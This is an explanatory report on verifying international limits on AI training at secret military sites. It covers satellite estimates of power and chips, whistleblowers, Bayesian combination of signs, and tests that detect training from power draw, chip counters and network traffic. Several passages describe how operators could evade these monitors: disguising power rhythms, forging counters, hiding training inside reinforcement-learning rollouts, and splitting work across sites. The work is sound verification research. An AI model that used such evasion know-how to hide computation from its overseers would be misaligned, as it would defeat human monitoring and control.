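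At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. Where they had only a less direct figure to compare with, their estimates were 77 to 118 percent of it, but they had adjusted the formula partly to fit these data. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications suggest that their cooling capacity estimates could be off by up to a factor of two.

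Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Military sites would be harder to assess because few permits or company statements are public for classified buildings. Epoch AI checks its images against such documents, and it had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database were in the United States.

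Cooling equipment also shows only how much computing a building could support. A ministry could install 20 megawatts of cooling at the start, fill a third of the building with chips and add the rest years later without changing anything outside. Analysts can sometimes tell whether the equipment is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists one building at Huawei's Horinger data center in China as operational, partly because moving fans left colored traces in the image. Analysts could also photograph a new hall before it has a roof, when the foundations may show how many rows of computers the builders plan.

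Even an exact chip count would not show whether the chips were training a model or processing images. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar problem with suspected nuclear weapons sites, where the visual signs are so subtle and varied that no automatic method can determine whether a site is making weapons.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose that images suggest an enclave has 15 megawatts of IT power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts themselves and about 150 with the rest of their servers and the network. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip:

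15,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip = 10,000 H100s

Other chips give a different answer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimate the IT power and computing capacity of two sites, which gives these conversions:

| Chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 15 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's at Horinger, 2026 | 2.1 kW | 7,100 |
| H100s | 1.5 kW | 10,000 |
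| Google's at Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 kW | 12,600 |
| Google's at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 34,000 |

Analysts usually infer the type of chip from what the owner has bought, which is difficult if a ministry buys in secret. Even if they knew that the enclave used H100s, a power estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction would leave a range of 7,100 to 14,000 chips. A cap of 8,000 falls within that range, so analysts could not tell from the images whether the enclave exceeded it.

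Changes are easier to measure than totals. If the number of identical cooling units doubles, so does cooling capacity, even if analysts have misjudged the capacity of each unit. But analysts could miss a ministry that replaced old chips with more efficient ones. For example, Epoch AI expects computing capacity at Omaha to grow about 4.5-fold by late 2028 while IT power grows only 1.7-fold.

### Heat and electricity

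Thermal images could show whether a building is in use. Landsat 8, an older satellite, has thermal pixels about 100 meters across, so each covers 10,000 square meters, five times the area that Koopmanschap and Barten give for a building with 10,000 H100-equivalents. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with much smaller pixels of 3.5 meters. The company said that the image revealed activity inside the building. However, the building's owner mines bitcoin, and such computing produces the same heat as AI training. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

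Electricity records could show use over a longer period. Data centers draw nearly constant power, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run constantly. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

Wasil and colleagues think analysts could convert a data center's energy use into a rough estimate of its FLOP. If the 15-megawatt enclave ran its 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 100 days, it would perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Other states could use this estimate to judge how large a model the enclave could have trained, but not whether it trained one.

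A state can also generate its own power. Gas turbines are visible from above, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment is normal. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a navy could in principle run that many on such reactors instead of the public grid. Many ordinary bases have backup generators, so on-site power is a weak sign unless it grows far beyond what the declared equipment needs.

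### Purchases of chips and network equipment

Customs records can reveal chips that a state has not declared. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Such data can show that a country has imported more chips than its known data centers need, but not which building received the chips.

Procurement documents are sometimes more specific. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents about data center projects in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state closely monitors the Uyghur population. Local governments had published these documents or left them accessible, but a military is less likely to leave records of a secret purchase in public view.

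Buyers can hide behind front companies and forged papers, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* argues that even sophisticated nuclear smugglers leave traces in public trade data. But an unknown company buying electrical equipment is a poor sign of a treaty violation, because ordinary businesses use similar methods to hide. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that American developers conceal their projects behind obscure holding companies for as long as possible, and that Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

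Network equipment could be more revealing than chips because large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips. Teague and colleagues cite a design that connects 8,192 chips using 292 switches (the devices that route data between servers), about one for every 28 chips. A finished model can run on a much smaller group of chips, and separate copies need to exchange little data. If a ministry said it only wanted to translate documents but ordered hundreds of fast switches, other states could reasonably ask why. It might reply that it also runs weapons simulations, which need fast networks too, or that it had bought the manufacturer's standard design.

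### Researchers and whistleblowers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a bomb. He was right that the work was secret, although many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar.

Foreign governments could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing and speaking at conferences. Suppose that 50 of the 500 leading researchers stop in an average year, and that chance makes the number vary between about 37 and 63. If a government moved another 30 into an enclave, the total of about 80 would stand out. The government could avoid this by moving ten a year, or by choosing people at companies that already publish little. Researchers who stop publishing might also have joined a lawful military project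 or a secretive startup.

Job advertisements are another possible sign. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that borrows its approach from anti-money-laundering work, proposes combining them with data on building permits, electricity and water. The most telling advertisement for an enclave would be for someone with both a security clearance and experience training models on thousands of chips. A lawful plan to fine-tune models on classified data, like the Pentagon's, would require some of the same skills on a smaller scale.

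An insider could provide much stronger evidence than any of these signs. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, gave a British newspaper photographs of an underground plant that made plutonium for weapons. Foreign governments had known about Dimona for more than 25 years, and American inspectors had visited it in the 1960s without finding the plant. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, who then spent 18 years in prison.

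Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programs fairly quickly, but that the programs' success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. If 100 people knew and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A state could therefore lower the chance of a report by telling most of the engineers that the run was within the limit.

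Rewards might encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues describe an American program in which people who report financial fraud receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. However, the US government was protecting them from a company, whereas a whistleblower in an enclave would be accusing the government. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees have a chance to speak even if the state blocks other contact.

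Foreign intelligence services could also recruit people inside the project. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their AI work, and that fear of what AI might do could persuade some of them to talk. But AI makes it easier for people to invent plausible projects, colleagues and documents and sell them as intelligence. Mulligan cites an AI system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, it would flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest people as liars.

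### Idle chips and unexpectedly good models

Displacement could also leave traces at the monitored sites that lose the work. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips and normally uses 30 percent of them for experiments. If its best engineers leave for an enclave and that share falls to 10 percent, 10,000 chips become idle or available for other work. Chips could also become free because the company had just finished a model or lost a large customer. The company could hide the change by running unnecessary experiments. Verifiers who reran samples would confirm that the company had described its work correctly, but not that the work had any purpose. Monitors could also look for a rise in government work at commercial sites, since moving that work out of an enclave might free chips there.

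The finished model might reveal the violation if it performed better than its declared training could explain. Suppose the hypothetical defense ministry declared 10^25 FLOP but used 5 × 10^25. Analysts could test the model and find that it matched others trained with five times the declared computation. But if better methods cut the computation needed threefold each year, the ministry could have achieved the same result within its declared computation by having methods about a year and a half ahead. Training on secret data or on a stronger model's answers might also explain the result.

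Large gaps would be harder to explain away because a hundredfold difference would require a lead of more than four years. Analysts would still need access to the model, and a ministry that used it only for planning or intelligence would have no reason to provide it. They might have to infer its abilities after training had ended, from evidence such as unusually skilled cyberattacks, which human experts or several weaker models might also have carried out.

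### How weak signs combine

Observers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, to combine signs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 enclaves are doing restricted training. Before looking for signs, an observer should give each enclave a 5 percent probability of being one of the 50. If a sign appears at 80 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of the other 950, it appears at 40 enclaves that are doing restricted training and 95 that are not. The probability that an enclave with the sign is doing restricted training is therefore 40/135, or about 30 percent.

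A second sign with the same rates raises this to about 77 percent if the two are independent. Independence here means that the first sign doesn't change the chance of seeing the second, both among enclaves that host restricted training and among those that don't.

| Enclaves | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of restricted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| With the first sign | 40 | 95 | 30% |
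| With two independent signs | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| With two related signs | 36 | 57 | 39% |

The last row covers two related signs. New chips need both electricity and cooling, so an enclave that shows growth in one will usually show growth in the other, whether or not it hosts restricted training. The row assumes that, among enclaves with the first sign, the second appears at 90 percent of those that host restricted training and 60 percent of those that don't. If the second sign always accompanied the first, the probability of restricted training would stay at 30 percent.

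Signs that seem unrelated can also have a common innocent cause. A military that expands its lawful use of AI will buy chips, add power and hire engineers at the same time. Separate intelligence reports can also share a source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account.

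All the rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for displacement. The most important rate is how often a sign appears at innocent enclaves. If military computing is growing so fast that 40 percent of innocent enclaves show the first sign, that sign raises the probability of displacement from 5 percent to only about 10. Under the original rates, the absence of the first sign lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

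At 77 percent, nearly one accusation in four would be wrong. That level of reliability might be enough to request an explanation or an inspection, but other governments would probably want stronger evidence before imposing penalties.

### Could a state hide the signs?

A determined state could use smaller sites or conceal its equipment better. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centers. In testing, it detected every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centers use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

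Small sites take longer to train a model. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 1-megawatt site could run about 670 H100s, which would need 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 44 days to reach 10^24. This answers the objection well if the training threshold is high, but poorly if it is low or the state can link many sites. The test also measured how well the program could recognize unknown sites, whereas observers of an enclave already know its location and can compare new images with old ones, whatever its size.

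Hiding a data center can create other visible signs. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect the heat in open coastal water, but they could observe the shipyards and the 20 to 30 ships able to lay the necessary power cables. Maintenance would also be very difficult. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

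They add that a state would attract suspicion by trying to keep observers away, for example by closing an area of sea. This argument is weaker for an enclave, since military sites normally have closed areas and underground rooms. A roof over the cooling equipment might look unusual, but the ministry could say it was there to protect against drones.

Restricted training is hardest to detect from outside when a state does not need to expand its enclave. El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons supercomputer, has enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 67 days. Its operators could switch from simulations to restricted training without adding chips, cooling or power, and the building would look the same from above. Other states would have to rely on informants, intercepted messages or noticing that researchers had gone missing to learn of the run before it ended.

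## Experiments on telling training from other work

If El Capitan switched from simulations to restricted training, nobody outside could see the change, but instruments on its power cables or network might detect it. A state could let other governments install a few such instruments in an enclave or at its boundary without showing them any code or data. In experiments published in 2026, researchers used electrical current or chips' built-in counters to tell training from other work with at least 97 percent accuracy. They tested at most eight chips at a time, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

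### Why training leaves a pattern

In a large training run, each chip processes its own batch of data, and those that finish early wait for the slowest before they all exchange results. Chips use more power while calculating than while exchanging data, so the group's total power demand rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange.

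Chips that run finished models usually have no such shared rhythm. Their power use fluctuates irregularly because users' requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths.

Even a single chip behaves differently during training. After calculating an answer, it works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates them all. This update moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less current.

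The exchange of results also produces heavy network traffic. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that this traffic grows with the size of the model. In two language models, it was 7.5 and 29.4 times the traffic between chips holding different layers of the model. Running a finished model produces far less traffic.

### Measurements on chips and servers

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters, which record power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort recordings into categories.

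An operator who controls a chip's software could forge these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data.

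*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe on one H200, but its program was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble it.

| Study | Sample | Result | Errors | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 98.2% of recordings classified correctly | 3.06% of other work flagged as training | 43–87% detected for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
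| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly | 3% misclassified | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

All three studies included operators who tried to mislead the monitor. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the operator knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their most difficult disguise to at least 98 percent by adding a check for the brief dip in current. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

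A 43 percent detection rate may be good enough for a run that lasts months. If each recording had an independent 43 percent chance of detecting the run, ten recordings would detect it with 99.6 percent probability. But the recordings might not be independent, since a disguise that works against a classifier once may work every time.

False alarms are a bigger problem at the scale of an enclave. With an error rate of 3.06 percent, a classifier would flag about 300 of 10,000 chips that were not training in every round of recordings. Kimpson reduced false alarms by requiring the program to flag three of five successive recordings. Even so, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,000 an hour across 10,000 chips, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Verifiers could look for many chips that behave suspiciously in sync. Rahman and Tajdari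 detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, partly because the traffic between the chips revealed it.

Kimpson's method has another weakness in an enclave. Verifiers must first record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during this recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as permitted and later miss it. An incomplete recording causes false alarms. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. An agency that often introduced new software would have to invite the verifiers back each time or put up with constant alarms.

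*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes later if the chip is busy with something else. The paper describes the delays as rough indicators of activity, not proof. The puzzles also take up computing power that the agency could otherwise use for its own work.

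### A meter on the building's power supply

A ministry might accept one meter outside the computer hall more readily than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

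They also simulated eight disguises. The most effective hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the program detected 87 percent of runs disguised this way within a day, at a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In small experiments on a real chip, the two strongest disguises required 93 and 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. If the lower figure held for large models, a forbidden one-year run would take almost two years.

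These detection rates come entirely from simulated power data. The model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of ordinary use themselves and have not compared it with a real data center. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand could also hide the rhythm. It would not be suspicious in itself, because data center operators already treat the power swings as an engineering problem.

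Some lawful work would set off the meter too. Processing satellite images in large batches might produce a similar rhythm, and permitted fine-tuning certainly could. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data would therefore trigger alarms even if every run stayed within the limit. The meter would be more useful if the agreement banned all training in the enclave.

Total energy use is a poor guide to the size of a run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the data. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for other work. Based on measurements of A100s, the H100's predecessor, the paper calculates that a meter might fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The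 figure exceeds 100 because hidden work could use a faster number format. A schedule constructed for the paper hid at least 41 percent.

If the 41 percent figure also applied to H100s, an enclave with 8,000 of them could hide 10^26 FLOP in about a year. Openly training on every chip at 40 percent utilization would take about as long, so checking total energy use would limit training barely more than a capacity cap alone. Kimpson and colleagues cut the hidden share to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions, which include rerunning the declared work. The enclave would then need almost seven years to hide 10^26 FLOP, but only 25 days to hide 10^24.

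### Network traffic

Network records can show which chips work together. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. Their software identified 19 separate training jobs from one minute of records from a 2,880-chip cluster, and the users confirmed them. In a separate test on five 1,024-chip jobs, it correctly worked out how each job divided the model and data among its chips.

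This test was much larger than those on power, but all the jobs were training and nobody tried to hide that. It does not show how often the software would mistake other work for training. In an enclave, the records might still expose a false declaration, for example if a ministry claimed to run only separate copies of a translation model while thousands of its chips exchanged large amounts of data at regular intervals.

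Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Verifiers could place them on the connections of individual chips, on servers or farther out. Taps farther from the chips reveal less of the work, which protects secrets but may make them less useful for verification.

### Making forbidden training impractical

Verifiers could also restrict the chips so that they run finished models well but train models poorly. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* compares several ways to do this.

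#### Bandwidth limits

Racks of AI chips can exchange about 400 gigabytes a second. The essay proposes a limit of 100 kilobytes a second for a rack with about 100 H100-equivalents. It bases this on Google's token volume, which was 480 trillion a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 20 kilobytes of text a second per rack. Under the limit, a 100-gigabyte model update would take almost 12 days to leave a rack.

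A looser limit might not work. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that methods for training across several sites could in theory need less than 100 megabits a second, 125 times the proposed limit.

Text would still get through easily, but a one-gigabyte satellite image would take nearly three hours to reach the rack. The limit would prevent El Capitan from running large weapons simulations and slow services that spread one model over several racks.

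Verifiers would have to make sure that no data bypassed the slow cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, radio jammers, sensors and surprise inspections to limit hidden links to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to transfer. MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price. The design is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the full system.

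#### Memory wipes

An operator could keep a hidden model in the chips' memory. To prevent this, verifiers could regularly have the chips fill their memory with specified random data, then request samples of it at short notice. A chip that had kept anything else in memory would lack space for all the random data and could not recreate the missing part in time. After the check, the operator would reload the permitted model through a faster connection.

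The check has to cover almost all the memory. To rule out a hidden one-gigabyte model on 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, it could miss no more than 0.005 percent of the total. The essay suggests wiping the memory every few minutes. Under the bandwidth limit, a three-gigabyte model would take eight hours to load, so the wipes would erase it long before it finished loading.

Permitted work would have to stop during each wipe. A long analysis would also lose its intermediate results unless the agency saved them elsewhere, but that storage could also hold a forbidden model.

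#### Rerunning declared work

Verifiers would need a record of a server's inputs and outputs to rerun a sample of its declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the rerun in a data center that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. However, identical chips can produce slightly different outputs from the same input. In current prototypes, according to the essay, about 1 percent of a server's output could come from an undeclared model without raising suspicion.

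*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for devices on the cables that enter and leave a data center. The devices would give verifiers only a hash of each piece of data, which is a short code computed from it. Verifiers could later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking, so the operator would have to store all the data until then. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

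Their devices are meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of a data center. They offer less protection in an enclave, because a ministry could train a forbidden model there and use it for planning or intelligence without taking it outside.

### Reinforcement learning

All these methods depend on a difference between training a model and using it, and reinforcement learning reduces that difference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift toward reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an existing model for succeeding at tasks. The model writes several answers to each task, a program scores them, and the developers update the model before it writes the next set.

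In reinforcement learning, writing the answers often takes most of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that it took 49 to 58 percent of the time in their own tests, and they cite other work that found between 70 and more than 90 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that this stage can take 70 percent of the computing resources when answers are long. Developers use the same software for this stage as for serving customers.

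Developers can also divide reinforcement learning between two groups of chips. In the system that *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes, one group generates answers continuously, pausing only to receive a new version of the model, while the other group updates the model. An instrument on the first group would mostly record what looks like ordinary use. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no reinforcement learning, so their 97 percent accuracy may not apply to it.

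A state could therefore generate the answers on commercial chips and run only the model updates in a secret enclave. If generating the answers took 70 percent of the computation, an enclave with 8,000 H100-equivalents could support a run that would otherwise need about 27,000. Verifiers at the commercial site could detect this by rerunning samples, because the model there would keep changing and stop matching the declared one.

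The essay on slowing training considers a similar division, with 5 percent of a developer's computing power hidden in secret data centers. It concludes that bandwidth limits alone would hardly slow such a run. With today's training methods, any one of three stricter measures would probably be enough:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the monitored chips' computation;
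- memory wipes every few minutes;
- reruns so accurate that less than 0.01 percent of the output could carry hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, but later added that the first and third were probably workable. The author guessed that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that got around them, unless AI sped up the research.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether the computation a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning counts toward the training threshold. If writing answers took 70 percent of the computation and the treaty counted only the updates to the model, a state could use more than three times the permitted FLOP without breaking the rule. Counting everything would be safer, but verifiers who estimated FLOP from chip-hours would then need to know which kind of training had taken place. Epoch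 AI assumes that chips reach only 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in earlier training.

### What a classified site could accept

Instruments can reveal secrets without reading any files. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and parameters, and others that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. Encryption does not fully protect network traffic either. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an observer can infer the topic of a conversation with an AI model from the size and timing of encrypted messages. At an intelligence agency, the topic alone might identify a target. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack that reconstructed 27 percent of a model's responses.

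The measures differ in how much they would expose and in how far researchers have tested them:

| Measure | Evidence so far | What the host might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the building's supply | Simulation | When the site is busiest |
| Probe on each chip | Tests on one chip | Details of models, possibly some data |
| Built-in counters | Tests on up to eight chips; protection against forgery still a proposal | How hard each chip works |
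| Network records | Use on a commercial training platform | Size and organization of each job |
| Bandwidth limits | Simple devices proposed | Cable layout and amount of data moved |
| Memory wipes | Proposal | Amount of memory and when work stops |
| Rerunning samples | Early prototypes | Code and data, if the trusted facility leaks |

The meter is probably the easiest to accept because it combines the signals of thousands of chips. A rival could still learn from its readings that an agency was unusually busy, perhaps before a military operation. The host could release the readings a few weeks late, but other states would then have less time to respond to a violation.

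Probes on individual chips might be acceptable if they took fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, but they did not test how much less a spy could learn from the reduced data.

An agency would be most likely to refuse reruns of its real work, because they require its secret data. MIRI's defenses against hidden links would also be difficult, because inspectors could open servers, X-ray parts and take some away to destroy them, including parts that had handled secret data.

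A ministry could reduce these conflicts by splitting its work between two halls. It could translate documents and answer analysts' questions in one with slow links, and run image analysis and simulations in the other, with fast links, a power meter and a strict capacity cap. The ministry could still use the first hall to generate answers for reinforcement learning, so verifiers would also need to check how often that hall received a new model.
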